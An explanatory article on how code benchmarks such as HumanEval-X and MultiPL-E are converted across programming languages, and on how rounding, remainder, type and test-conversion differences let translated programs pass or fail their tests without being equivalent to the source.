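# Semantic equivalence in multilingual code-translation benchmarks: how translated problems and solutions diverge while passing their tests, and how to check them

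## How one set of problems becomes a benchmark in many languages, and what equivalence means

A code benchmark is a fixed collection of programming problems, each with an automatic check, that researchers use to measure how well a language model writes programs. A language model is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text, including code, to produce more of it. The best-known code benchmark, HumanEval, was released by OpenAI in 2021 and covers only Python. Researchers who want to test a model in Java, Go or Rust usually convert HumanEval's problems instead of writing new ones. They may convert the problems into five, ten or twenty-five languages, and then compare the model's scores across them.

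The comparison depends on how accurately the problems are converted, because a converted problem may require something slightly different from the Python original. Similarly, a model's translation of a program may run and pass every test but still compute something different from the original. Detecting such differences requires defining what makes two programs in different languages equivalent, and that definition involves more choices than one might expect.

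### The parts of a problem

For *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote HumanEval's 164 problems by hand, because models train on much of the code on GitHub, which already holds solutions to many public contest problems. Each problem has four parts. The signature is the line that names the function and its arguments. The description, or docstring, explains in English what the function should do, usually with an example or two. The reference solution, or canonical solution, is the function body that the benchmark provides as correct. The test suite is a set of inputs with expected outputs, with 7.7 tests per problem on average. A model receives the signature and description and writes the body, and a script then runs the tests on it.

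One of the easier problems, `incr_list`, takes a list of numbers and adds one to each. Its reference solution is a single line. Even so, a Java version needs a decision at every part:

- Python's signature gives the argument's type as `list` and stops there. Java code normally gives the element type too, so somebody has to work out from the examples that the elements are integers.
- The description shows its examples at a Python prompt, in Python's list notation. Other descriptions mention `None` or `True`, which Java spells differently.
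- The reference solution uses a list comprehension, a construct that Java lacks.
- A Python test compares two lists with `==`. Between two Java lists, `==` is true only if both are the same object in memory, so a word-for-word conversion of the test would fail a correct program.

Benchmark builders make these decisions in different ways. Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2023) built HumanEval-X, presented in *CodeGeeX*, by rewriting every problem by hand in C++, Java, JavaScript and Go. MultiPL-E uses a fixed, rule-based program to translate signatures, values and tests. Other builders use a language model to write solutions in the new language, then keep the ones that pass the tests.

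The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems solved, by the test suite's verdict, with a single attempt. One attempt per problem makes for a noisy number, so Chen and colleagues drew $n = 200$ programs per problem, counted the $c$ that passed, and averaged this estimate over the problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ programs picked from the $n$ all fail. For $k = 1$ the whole expression reduces to $c/n$. The 12-billion-parameter version of Codex, which the paper introduced, scored 28.8% on average, but its chance of passing varied widely between problems. On three problems that the paper prints, it was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

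### Writing a program and translating one

The same problems are used for two tasks, code generation and code translation. Jiang, Liu and colleagues, in their survey *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (2026), describe code generation as a map from natural language to one or more programming languages. They describe code translation as a map from the language a program is written in (the source language) to the language it is translated into (the target language).

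In code generation, the problem description defines the correct output, and the test suite serves as a proxy for that description. In code translation, the correct output is whatever the source program returns, including results that its author would call a bug.

The HumanEval problem `solution` illustrates the difference between writing a program from a description and translating existing code. The description asks for the sum of the odd elements in even positions of a non-empty list, but doesn't say whether positions count from 0 or 1. A model that writes from the description has to infer that they count from 0 because the example `[5, 8, 7, 1]` gives 12, which is 5 + 7. A translator can see this in the Python code. The description also rules out empty lists, so a Java program written from it may crash on one and still be correct. The Python code returns 0 for an empty list, so a translation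 that crashes has changed the program's behaviour, unless equivalence is required only for non-empty lists.

For the translation task, Zheng and colleagues give the model the source program and the signature in the target language. They withhold the description so that the model can't ignore the source program and solve the problem from scratch. Yuki, Zeng and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision*. This precaution makes sense because no test suite can distinguish a translation from an independent solution. But withholding the description often removes the only statement of which inputs are valid.

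Code translation has its own metric, computational accuracy, which is the share of translations whose outputs match the source program's on the test inputs. *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (2020) introduced it along with the translation model TransCoder. Earlier work mostly scored translations by textual overlap with a human-written version, but the TransCoder experiments showed that overlap is a poor measure of whether a translation behaves correctly. From C++ to Java, 3.1% of the translations matched the human-written version exactly, while 60.9% returned the same outputs. Later definitions omit a detail of the original procedure, which compared each translation's outputs with those of a human-written function in the *target* language, taken from a website that publishes solutions in several languages. A match therefore shows that the translation agrees with the source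 program only if the source program and that function agree with each other.

Pass@1 and computational accuracy are the same number when each problem gets one attempt and the expected outputs come from running the source program. They can differ once somebody edits the expected outputs for a target language, as HumanEval-X's builders did where languages round halves differently.

### What it means for two programs to agree

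Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Supervised Learning for Sequential-to-Parallel Code Translation*, give a definition that carries over to any pair of languages. Let $P$ be the source program, $Q$ its translation, and $D$ the set of valid inputs, the domain. The two are semantically equivalent if

$$\text{for all } x \in D: \quad P(x) = Q(x)$$

In $P(x) = Q(x)$, $P(x)$ might be a Python value and $Q(x)$ a Java value, so we need conventions for which values count as equal. Some are routine, such as matching `None` with `null`, but others require a decision. The test scripts behind *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* require exact equality for integers and strings but allow floating-point numbers a small relative error. When a function returns nothing, they compare the changes it made to its arguments. A full set of conventions must also specify whether error messages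 and printed text count as results, and how large integers may get, since Python's integers have no upper limit and Java's ordinary ones do.

Jiang and colleagues call equivalence "language-relative". Their example is a C program with undefined behaviour, meaning that for some inputs the C standard doesn't fix what happens. A Rust translation that removes the undefined behaviour is arguably better than the original but, strictly, not identical to it. The neat solution is to exclude those inputs from $D$, but somebody has to make that decision too and write it down.

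A one-line function that returns a remainder shows how much depends on $D$. In Python the line is `return a % n`, and a literal Java translation only adds a semicolon.

| a | n | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| -9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| -7 | 3 | 2 | -1 |

The `%` operator can give different results in different languages when one of the numbers is negative. In Python, `-7 % 3` is 2 because the quotient is rounded down to -3, while in Java it is -1 because the quotient is truncated to -2. As Rabbi, Saha and Yang (2026) note in *Beyond Translation Accuracy*, the result takes the sign of the divisor in Python and of the dividend in Java and C. They list this among the differences that let translated code run without an error but return the wrong output.

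The Java version always passes a test suite with only non-negative inputs, and it may still pass if one negative number is added, as the row for -9 shows. Whether the Java version is wrong depends on $D$. The two programs are equivalent if $D$ contains only non-negative dividends and positive divisors, but not if it contains all integers (apart from a divisor of zero).

A realistic example is HumanEval's `solution`, which checks for odd numbers with `lst[i] % 2 == 1`. In Python, `-3 % 2` is 1, so -3 counts as odd. In Java it is -1, so a literal translation skips every negative odd number. For the list `[-3]`, Python returns -3 and Java returns 0. The problem description specifies a list of integers, which allows negative numbers, but its three examples contain only positive ones.

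### Why tests settle only part of it

No tool can correctly report, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. Ke and colleagues cite Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no algorithm can correctly answer, for every program, any non-trivial question about what programs compute. Given any program $M$ and a program $P$ that returns a result, we can build a program $Q$ that runs $M$, discards its result, and then does whatever $P$ does. If $M$ finishes, $Q$ is equivalent to $P$, but if $M$ runs forever, $Q$ never returns anything. A perfect equivalence checker would therefore also determine whether $M$ finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all programs.

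The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all pairs, but it's still possible to prove something about a particular pair, or to run every input when $D$ is small and both programs are sure to stop. A computer can run a function of one 32-bit integer on all of its roughly 4.3 billion inputs. With two such integers there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ inputs, which would take more than 580 years at a billion per second.

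So a benchmark runs a small number of inputs from $D$ and accepts the program if its outputs are all correct. If a translation is wrong on 1% of $D$ and somebody draws ten test inputs at random, the chance that all ten miss the fault is 0.99¹⁰, about 90%. TransCoder's scripts used ten random inputs per function, and their builders knew that naive sampling was not enough. One of the functions checks whether a string of digits represents a number divisible by 13. Random strings of letters could all give "false", and a translation that always returned "false" would then pass. The builders therefore drew some strings from digits only, and manually checked every function whose output was the same on all ten inputs.

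Some papers report line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run at least once during the tests, as evidence that a test suite is thorough. Ke and colleagues reach 99% on average with five tests per pair of programs, and take this to show that the tests are robust. But line coverage is weak evidence for equivalence. The remainder function has one line, so the single input (7, 3) covers all of it.

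### From wrong verdicts to wrong scores

A *false pass* is a program that passes the tests although it is not equivalent to the source program, like the Java remainder function when tested only on non-negative inputs. A *false failure* is an equivalent program that fails the tests.

False failures mostly come from the build commands, time limits and tests used to evaluate a program. Rabbi and colleagues examined 150 failed translations by the model GPT-4o, looking for ones that passed once the evaluation set-up was corrected and the translated code was left unchanged. They found C programs that failed because the build command left out the flag for the mathematics library, and correct Python programs that ran out of time under limits meant for fast C++ code. They also found that when a model converted Python tests to Java, it introduced errors in roughly 5–10% of the cases from EvalPlus,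 a version of HumanEval with more tests, and some correct Java programs failed as a result. Only one person reviewed each failure, so the borderline judgments are less certain than the clear ones.

Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTransBenchmark*, scored the same outputs of the model Codestral with several methods for extracting the program from the surrounding text. Codestral's computational accuracy was 23.7% with the crudest method and 56.3% with the best. With the crudest method, more than half of the translations that could pass failed because of stray sentences around the code.

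The two kinds of error combine into one formula. Let $e$ be the share of a model's translations that are truly equivalent, $a$ the share of the non-equivalent ones that pass anyway, and $b$ the share of the equivalent ones that fail. The observed pass rate is

$$q = e(1-b) + (1-e)\,a$$

The first term counts equivalent translations that pass, and the second counts false passes. In a hypothetical example with $a = 0.25$ and $b = 0.05$, a model with $e = 0.80$ scores 0.76 + 0.05 = 0.81, and a model with $e = 0.95$ scores 0.9025 + 0.0125 = 0.915. The true gap of 15 points shrinks to 10.5 because the formula multiplies the gap between any two models with the same $a$ and $b$ by $1 - a - b$, here 0.70. The weaker model's score is 1 point too high and the stronger model's is 3.5 points too low, so a reader who saw only the weaker model's score might conclude that the benchmark is accurate.

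If $a$ and $b$ were known, one could solve for $e$. Usually nobody has measured them, and they may differ between models. Take two more invented models, both with $b = 0.05$. The first has $e = 0.90$ and makes blatant mistakes, so $a = 0.10$ and it scores 0.865. The second is a worse translator, with $e = 0.85$, but its mistakes are subtle, so $a = 0.50$ and it scores higher, at 0.8825.

$a$ may rise as models improve. A program that doesn't compile can't pass, so $a$ is zero for compilation errors. Yuki and colleagues compared a model before and after training on 22,755 translations. Successes rose by 3,129 and compilation errors fell by 1,684, and they attribute more than half of the gain to this fall. As compilation errors disappear, programs that run and return something make up a larger share of the remaining incorrect translations, and only those programs can be false passes. This is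 an inference from the kinds of error, not a measurement of $a$.

### Where the translated benchmarks stood in 2026

These benchmarks are still in use. *Bootstrapping Code Translation with Weighted Multilanguage Exploration* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports computational accuracy on HumanEval-X and on TransCoder's test set. In August 2026 Yuki and colleagues built HumanEval-X++ from HumanEval-X's programs in six source languages, using MultiPL-E's conversion rules to produce signatures and tests in 25 target languages. In October *UltraData-Code* (2026) compared sets of training data by a model's pass@1 on MultiPL-E. Newer problem sets are also becoming multilingual. *Multi-LCB* (2026) extends LiveCodeBench, originally a Python benchmark, to several languages.

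Not all code-translation studies use these benchmarks. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran 67,071 translations, with computational accuracy as their main metric, on other problem collections. They rejected HumanEval-X because it lacked some of the languages they needed. They also judged that MultiPL-E and MBXP, another converted benchmark, lacked reliable test coverage, but they say so only briefly and give no figures. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques*, list eleven translation benchmarks, including HumanEval-X, but run their own experiments on three others.

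Converted tests are now used to train models as well as to score them. Wu and colleagues use MultiPL-E's rules to convert Python tests to Java and C++, and reward the model whenever a translation compiles and passes them all. Passing translations then become source programs for further training, so an incorrect translation that passes earns the full reward and may be the starting point for later ones. Yuki and colleagues build their training data on similar tests and argue that, because the conversion follows fixed rules, "a translated test is exactly as trustworthy as its Python original". That is fair for a single test, provided the rules are right, but doubtful for a whole test suite. For example, a few non-negative inputs may be enough to catch the mistakes people make with remainders in Python, but a literal Java translation will pass on the same inputs even though Java's remainders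 can differ from Python's when a number is negative.

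## HumanEval-X: solutions rewritten by hand, with tests changed for each language

Zheng and colleagues at Tsinghua University, Zhipu AI and Huawei released HumanEval-X in September 2022 to test CodeGeeX, their 13-billion-parameter code model, in several languages. For each of HumanEval's 164 problems, they rewrote the description, reference solution and test suite by hand in C++, Java, JavaScript and Go. With the Python originals, that makes 820 problem-solution pairs, 656 of them new.

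Rewriting by hand allowed HumanEval-X to follow each language's conventions. The function `greatest_common_divisor` became `greatestCommonDivisor` in JavaScript and `GreatestCommonDivisor` in Go. The description moved above the function, because only Python puts it inside. `True` became `true`, and single quotes became double quotes where the language requires them. The wording also changed in `move_one_ball`, a problem about sorting a list by rotating it, where the C++ description uses "vector", the C++ name for a resizable array.

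Zheng and colleagues call each reference solution "verified" but don't explain the word. They describe no step that compares solutions across languages, such as the Java solution with the Python one. Some solutions also needed repair within their own language. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports changes to between 30 and 50 solutions in each of C++, Java and JavaScript.

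### What the model sees when it translates

HumanEval-X supports translation between any two of its five languages, which gives 20 ordered pairs. The model receives the source program and the declaration in the target language, but neither the description nor the tests.

The target declaration fixes the function's name and types so the test script can call the translated function. The rest of the expected behaviour has to come from the source program.

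Scores depended heavily on the direction of translation. A version of CodeGeeX with extra training on translation reached a pass@1 of 58.0% from Go to Python but only 16.4% from Python to Go. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because the training data contained far more Python than Go, and because the Go compiler rejects any program with an unused variable or import, even if its logic is right. A low score for one target language may therefore have little to do with how well a model preserves meaning.

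### Expected outputs that differ between languages

Some library functions that look like counterparts return different results. Zheng and colleagues decided to adapt the tests to each language "rather than forcing the programs to return the same result for different languages". They give two examples:

- Python's `bin(3)` returns `"0b11"`, while Java's `Integer.toBinaryString(3)` returns `"11"`. They removed the `0b` prefix from the expected outputs in Java.
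- Python's `round` sends a half to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2 and 3.5 becomes 4. The usual rounding functions of the other four languages turn 2.5 into 3. They changed the expected outputs to match each language's own rounding.

They don't name the problems concerned or count the tests they changed. Both examples fit the HumanEval problem `rounded_avg`, though. It takes two positive integers, $n$ and $m$, averages all the integers from $n$ through $m$, rounds the average to the nearest integer and returns it in binary. If $n$ is greater than $m$, it returns -1. The Python reference solution adds up the integers in a loop and ends with this line:

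`return bin(round(summation/(m - n + 1)))`

The average of the consecutive integers from $n$ to $m$ is $(n+m)/2$. If $n+m$ is odd, it equals $2k+1$ for some integer $k$, and the average is $k + \tfrac{1}{2}$. Python rounds this to whichever of $k$ and $k+1$ is even, while Java's `Math.round` always rounds it to $k+1$. The results differ exactly when $k is even$, which means $n+m$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. This happens for about a quarter of valid inputs.

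HumanEval's Python tests for this problem include four inputs whose average ends in a half:

| n | m | Average | Python's `round` | Java's `Math.round` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 964 | 977 | 970.5 | 970 | 971 |
| 996 | 997 | 996.5 | 996 | 997 |
| 560 | 851 | 705.5 | 706 | 706 |
| 185 | 546 | 365.5 | 366 | 366 |

For the inputs 964 and 977, the Python test's expected output is `"0b1111001010"`, which is 970 in binary. In a Java test that follows both of Zheng and colleagues' rules, the expected output would be `"1111001011"`, which is 971 in binary without the `0b` prefix.

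### A faithful translation that fails

What this does to translation is an inference from the stated rules, not a result that Zheng and colleagues report. Java has a second rounding function, `Math.rint`, which sends halves to the nearest even number as Python does. A translator who knows both functions can write the last line in at least four ways. Here `avg` stands for the average of the integers from 964 through 977:

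| Java expression | Result | Same as Python? | Passes the adapted test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"0b" + Integer.toBinaryString((int) Math.rint(avg))` | `"0b1111001010"` | Yes | No |
| `Integer.toBinaryString((int) Math.rint(avg))` | `"1111001010"` | No, prefix missing | No |
| `"0b" + Integer.toBinaryString((int) Math.round(avg))` | `"0b1111001011"` | No, wrong number | No |
| `Integer.toBinaryString((int) Math.round(avg))` | `"1111001011"` | No, both | Yes |

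Every translation equivalent to the Python fails, so $b = 1$ for this problem in the earlier formula. A program passes only if it differs from the Python in both respects. Equivalent translations would fail even on ordinary inputs, because the prefix is wrong whether or not the average ends in a half.

The model can't tell from the prompt that the test requires 971 without a prefix. The source program implies 970 with a prefix, the target declaration gives only a name and types, which can't express a rounding rule, and the prompt contains neither the description nor the tests. A model passes only if it replaces each Python function with the Java function most similar in name or purpose. The same word-for-word method gives wrong remainders when it copies `%` from Python to Java.

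The same fault occurs in the reverse direction. A Java reference solution that passes its own adapted tests returns `"1111001011"`. A faithful Python translation returns the same string and fails the Python test. The rounding rule alone can cause this conflict in all eight ordered language pairs that include Python.

One problem out of 164 is worth 0.6 percentage points. That is negligible at 42.0%, the best pass@1 from Python to Java in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, but it matters more near the top of the scale. A perfect translator could score at most 163/164, or 99.4%, and a model that scored 100% would have produced at least one translation that isn't equivalent. If the builders changed tests in more problems, a perfect translator's maximum score is even lower.

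Scores that allow many attempts can hide the conflict completely. Suppose a model writes the faithful version of `rounded_avg` in 90% of its attempts and the version that passes the tests in the other 10%. Its pass@1 on the problem is 10%, but with 100 attempts the chance of at least one pass is $1 - 0.9^{100}$, or more than 99.99%. The problem then looks solved, although only the unfaithful attempts passed.

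### Why adapted tests make sense for writing code

Zheng and colleagues' choice to change the tests for each language is reasonable for code generation. A Java programmer who reads "round the answer to the nearest integer and convert that to binary" will probably use `Math.round` and `Integer.toBinaryString`. If the tests required Python's results, the Java version of the problem would also test knowledge of Python's library. The Python version wouldn't have that extra difficulty, so comparing the two scores would be biased against Java.

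Those scores depend heavily on the expected outputs. When Zheng and colleagues sorted the results of four models on the generation task, wrong answers were the most common kind of error. Their share ranged from 44% to 75% in every language except Go, where many programs failed to compile. A Java program that returned Python's results would count as a wrong answer.

One of their experiments also treats the five versions as a single problem. They gave a model 100 attempts, spread them over the languages, and counted the problem as solved if any attempt passed in any language. If language $i$ gets $n_i$ of the attempts, and $c_i$ of the $n$ programs sampled in that language pass, the estimated success rate is

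$$1 - \prod_i \binom{n-c_i}{n_i} \Big/ \binom{n}{n_i}$$

Each factor is the chance that all the attempts in one language fail. CodeGeeX solved 60.9% of the problems when it made all 100 attempts in Python, and 62.4% when it made 20 attempts in each of the five languages. For this purpose, it's enough that the five versions of a problem describe the same task in the everyday sense and accept each language's usual way of doing it.

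Still, `rounded_avg` is an awkward case even for generation. Its description doesn't specify how to round halves, but one of its examples does. For 20 and 33 the average is 26.5, and the example gives `"0b11010"`, which is 26. If the Java description kept that number, it contradicts the adapted tests. If somebody changed it to 27, the description matches the tests, but the problem is no longer the same as the Python one. Zheng and colleagues mention changing quotation marks and keywords in the descriptions, but they don't mention changing the numbers in the examples.

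A different HumanEval problem, `closest_integer`, avoids the trouble by stating that halves round away from zero, so 14.5 becomes 15 and -14.5 becomes -15. Its tests don't need to be adapted for Java. A Java programmer can see from the description that `Math.round` would be wrong here, because it turns -14.5 into -14.

### Why the argument doesn't carry over to translation

In translation, the source program defines the correct output, even where a Java programmer would normally write something different. Suppose a company translates a program from Python to Java, and other software reads the program's output. That software may strip the first two characters of every binary string to remove the `0b` prefix. If an idiomatic Java translation omitted the prefix, the software would strip two digits of the number instead.

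The rounding difference is more serious than the prefix difference. `"0b11"` and `"11"` are two ways to write 3 in binary, so a benchmark could treat them as equal. Its tests would then have to accept both forms, and a plain comparison with `"11"` accepts only one. A benchmark can't treat the rounded results as equal, because 970 and 971 are different numbers.

A benchmark for both generation and translation could keep two sets of expected outputs. The set adapted to each language would score generation. For translation, the builders would run the source programs, which they already have, on the test inputs and record the outputs separately for each source language. Alternatively, the prompt could state the target convention, but then the model would no longer be translating from the source program alone.

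In HumanEval-X++, Yuki and colleagues later combined the source programs from HumanEval-X with tests converted from the Python HumanEval. This fixes `rounded_avg` for translations from Python, since the expected outputs now come from Python, but it may break the problem for translations from Java. If the Java reference solution follows the adapted rules, a faithful Rust translation of it returns 971 without a prefix, while the converted test requires 970 with one. Running each source program against the converted tests before using it would detect such mismatches.

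### What HumanEvalPack took over

Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended the hand-written approach to six languages in *OctoPack* by adding Rust. Their benchmark, HumanEvalPack, tests instruction-following models on three tasks: writing a function from its description, repairing a function with a bug, and explaining a function in words. They decided against automatic conversion because they considered it error-prone and because existing converters translated only the tests, while repair and explanation also need a working solution in every language.

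HumanEvalPack is closely related to HumanEval-X, whose first author, Qinkai Zheng, also worked on OctoPack. BigCode, the research collaboration behind the project, states in its *Dataset Card for HumanEvalPack* that the Python part is identical to OpenAI's HumanEval and describes the other languages as "similar to HumanEval-X but with additional cleaning". The card's source text, in BigCode's *HumanEvalPack*, links that cleaning to a list of Muennighoff's modifications, kept in a folder named after HumanEval-X. The OctoPack paper's description of the benchmark doesn't count or classify these modifications, so it doesn't show whether the adapted rounding and prefix tests were kept. The file history of BigCode's *humanevalpack* shows that a stray quotation mark was removed from the Python tests after the release.

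Adapted tests would do little harm in HumanEvalPack anyway, because none of its tasks involves translating code between programming languages. For the repair task, Muennighoff and colleagues put one bug in each of the 164 solutions in all six languages, 984 bugs in total. In `has_close_elements`, which checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a threshold, the bug is a missing call to `abs`. The prompt includes the faulty function and its tests, so the model can get the expected outputs from the tests, including any that follow an unusual convention.

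The explanation task is closer to translation because the original code determines the right answer. A model describes a function without seeing the original description, then writes the function again from its own explanation, and the tests score the second program. Unlike in translation, both programs are in the same language, so the reference solution and the tests follow the same convention.

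The 984 bugs can't be used for mutation testing, which measures how many faults a test suite catches. Muennighoff and colleagues wrote each bug so that at least one test would fail, so the detection rate is 100% by construction.

Muennighoff and colleagues left out the usage examples at the end of the Rust descriptions, because Rust is wordy and its type annotations make examples less necessary. Rust descriptions average 231 characters, against 354 for Python. But examples can convey more than types. In `rounded_avg`, only an example shows how to round halves, and in `solution`, the problem about odd elements in even positions, only an example shows that positions count from 0. Without those examples, the Rust descriptions don't give a model enough information to determine either rule.

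GPT-4 scored 86.6% in Python and 67.1% in Rust when writing code from descriptions. Some of that gap may come from the missing examples rather than from Rust itself, and Muennighoff and colleagues don't separate the two effects. For their own model, OctoCoder, they point to the small share of Rust in its training data (1.2%), which is probably the larger factor.

Tao, Yu and colleagues (2024) made a more general complaint about HumanEvalPack in *Unraveling the Potential of Large Language Models in Code Translation*, writing that benchmarks of this kind "do not ensure the equivalence of their solutions". This was one reason they built PolyHumanEval, whose solutions also went through peer review. They give no example of two solutions that disagree and no estimate of how many do, so the paper doesn't demonstrate an actual fault.

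It is fair as a point about guarantees. For their three tasks, Muennighoff and colleagues only needed each solution to be correct in its own language. In a translation benchmark, solutions must also be semantically equivalent across languages, which separate test suites can't establish, particularly if their expected outputs differ.

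## MultiPL-E: tests converted by rule, and what an audit of the Swift versions found

MultiPL-E keeps Python's expected outputs and changes only their notation, whereas Zheng and colleagues rewrote HumanEval by hand and changed the expected outputs where another language's conventions differ from Python's. *A Scalable and Extensible Approach to Benchmarking NL2Code for 18 Programming Languages* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) describes the 18 small programs used to build MultiPL-E, one for each target language. Each program translates a Python problem's signature, description and tests, but not its reference solution, so MultiPL-E has reference solutions only in Python.

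The converters are short because they don't translate function bodies. A Python function can contain any statement in the language, so translating it would take a full compiler, but a HumanEval test only applies the function to a constant and compares the result with another constant. The converter for JavaScript is 45 lines long, and the longest, for Swift, is 479. The same converters work on MBPP, Google's collection of basic Python exercises, from which MultiPL-E takes more than 400 problems.

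### How the conversion works

The HumanEval problem `largest_smallest_integers`, here shortened to `lsi`, takes a list of integers. It returns a pair: the largest negative integer and the smallest positive one, with `None` in place of either if the list has no such number. A converter handles the problem in five steps:

1. It writes the function's name and arguments in the target language. Perl functions have no named arguments, so the Perl converter adds lines that take the arguments from a special array and name them.
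2. If the target language requires types, it translates Python's type annotations. `lsi` returns two values of type `Optional[int]`, meaning an integer or `None`.
3. It translates the values in the tests recursively. For a list, it translates each element and then puts the results into the target language's notation for lists.
4. It chooses an equality test that compares data structures item by item, as Python's `==` does. Programmers call this deep equality.
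5. It replaces Python terms in the description. A "list" becomes an "array" in JavaScript and a "vector" in Rust.

Several of these steps involve a choice. JavaScript has no standard tuple type, so Python's lists and tuples both become arrays. Rust, Swift and Scala wrap an optional value that is present, so the number `n` becomes `Some(n)` if the declared type is optional, but stays `n` if it is a plain integer. The converter therefore needs the types even to translate the tests. Most HumanEval problems have type annotations, and Cassano and colleagues added the missing ones by hand. MBPP has none, so a program infers each type from the values in the tests.

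A type can also change what a function can compute. The function `has_close_elements` checks whether any two numbers are closer together than a threshold. A C++ record in Hugging Face's *Bud Eval Datasets* declares the numbers as `float`, which has 32 bits in C++ on ordinary computers but 64 in Python. Given 16,777,216 and 16,777,217 and a threshold of 0.5, the Python function returns false. A 32-bit `float` can't represent the second number and rounds it to the first, so a C++ function with this signature receives two equal numbers and returns true. No function body can fix this, because the rounding happens before the body runs. The two programs can be equivalent only if the domain $D$ excludes such numbers.

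The rules for descriptions replace words without accounting for their meaning. Perl has no Booleans, so "return True" becomes "return 1", and "return False" becomes a request for an empty string. The rules leave "integer" unchanged because problem authors often use it in its mathematical sense. One Rust description, in a copy of the data at blob42.xyz, contains a harmless error: it asks for "a rsthon function", apparently because a rule replaced the "py" in "python" with "rs".

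Cassano and colleagues measured how much the prompt text matters by giving Codex four versions of the HumanEval prompts. Replacing Python's terms had a small but statistically significant effect (p = 0.03). Converting the values in the examples had no detectable effect (p = 0.2), but removing the examples did (p < 0.001), and it lowered scores in several languages, including Rust. This makes it more plausible that the missing examples in HumanEvalPack's Rust descriptions lower its Rust scores.

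### One assertion in R and JavaScript

One of the tests for `lsi` uses a list that contains only zero. Zero is neither negative nor positive, so both results should be `None`. The published example of the conversion looks like this:

| Language | Test |
|---|---|
| Python | `assert lsi([0]) == (None, None)` |
| R | `if(!identical(lsi(c(0)), c(NULL, NULL))){quit('no', 1)}` |
| JavaScript | `assert.deepEqual(lsi([0]), [void 0, void 0]);` |

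In R, `c(...)` combines values into a vector, and the script stops with an error code if the two sides aren't identical. In JavaScript, `void 0` evaluates to `undefined`, which replaces `None`.

All three lines look equivalent, but R's `c` discards every `NULL`, so `c(NULL, NULL)` is a single `NULL` rather than a pair. The same conversion rule turns the expected output `(None, 1)` into `c(NULL, 1)`, which is just the number 1. An R program that keeps both positions by returning `list(NULL, 1)` therefore fails the `identical` test, while one that returns only 1 passes. In `lsi`, the sign of the number still shows which half of the pair it belongs to. If a function's two results could both be positive, `(None, 5)` and `(5, None)` would become the same expected output.

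The JavaScript version preserves the pair, but its comparison is looser than Python's. In Node.js, the usual program for running JavaScript outside a browser, `assert.deepEqual` by default compares simple values with `==`, which converts types first. It therefore accepts `null` for `undefined`, which is sensible. It also accepts the text `"1"` for the number 1, which is less sensible because adding 1 gives `"11"` for the text and 2 for the number. Node.js has a stricter comparison that would reject the text.

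These consequences follow from how R and Node.js work. Cassano and colleagues don't report any model output that passed or failed because of them.

### Missing problems and missing solutions

MultiPL-E leaves out three of HumanEval's 164 problems because their prompts contain a helper function in Python, which the converters can't translate. Cassano and colleagues changed two of the remaining 161 by replacing random test inputs with fixed ones. For some typed languages, MultiPL-E leaves out up to five more problems because they use types such as `Any`, which have no counterpart in those languages.

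The losses have since become slightly larger for at least one language. *MultiPL-E HumanEval*, a documentation page for the evaluation tool EvalScope, lists 161 problems for C++, 158 for Java and 154 for Go. A model's C++ and Go scores can therefore differ by up to about 4 percentage points even if it gets the same result on every problem the two sets share.

The missing solutions make faults harder to find. In Python, anyone can check the tests by running the reference solution. The converted tests have no reference solution, so a test suite that no correct program can pass looks the same as one for a hard problem. MultiPL-E's builders checked the prompts and tests of 23 problems by hand in every language, choosing problems with varied types and awkward values such as empty lists and `None`. They also read some of Codex's programs for these problems and wrote extra tests, including some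 they expected to fail.

Users and maintainers found more faults later. The changelog in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MultiPL-E* includes these repairs:

- Version 0.3.0 corrected prompts and tests in some statically typed languages. Java's pass rate on the HumanEval problems rose by about 2%.
- Version 3.0 corrected four Scala problems. In all four, the Python function returns `None` for some inputs, which suggests a fault in the rule for optional values.
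- Version 3.1.1 corrected the types in nine MBPP problems for TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript.

The TypeScript fault was a missing pair of parentheses. The converter wrote `string | number[]`, which means either one string or a list of numbers, instead of `(string | number)[]`, which means a list in which each element is a string or a number. A list that mixes strings and numbers doesn't match the converter's type, so a test with such a list fails the type check whatever code the model writes.

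A faulty conversion rule repeats its mistake wherever it applies. One faulty line in a converter affected nine problems, and one correction repaired them all. But scores from before and after a correction can't be compared. In version 3.2, the maintainers acknowledged issues that probably lower scores slightly in the existing languages, but left those prompts unchanged for the time being.

### What the Swift audit found

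Swift is strict about types, so it is a hard test for problems designed in Python. In *SwiftEval*, Petrukha, Kurliak and Stulova (2025) examined the Swift parts of existing benchmarks before writing their own. In MultiPL-E's HumanEval part, they found eight problems (about 5% of the set) that no model had solved even once.

They give two examples of the causes. One is an argument called `operator`, which is a reserved word in Swift. This matches HumanEval's `do_algebra`, which takes a list of operators and a list of numbers. Swift allows the name, but code in the body has to put it in backticks, and omitting them causes a compilation error. The problem is solvable, but it mostly tests whether the model uses the backticks.

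The other example is a test that requires Python's rounding of halves instead of Swift's. The test is unfair to a model that writes Swift from a description, but correct for a translation from Python. Zheng and colleagues made the opposite choice for HumanEval-X, with the opposite effect.

The MBPP part has more faults. Petrukha and colleagues found critical issues with tuples in 10% of its Swift problems, which would be roughly 40. In one of them, the function has to turn a list of integers into a tuple. A Python tuple can have any length, but in Swift a tuple of three integers and a tuple of four are different types, and a function has to declare which one it returns, so no Swift function can do this for lists of every length. In JavaScript, MultiPL-E turns both the list and the tuple into arrays, so the function can return its input unchanged. Both versions still count towards a comparison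 between languages.

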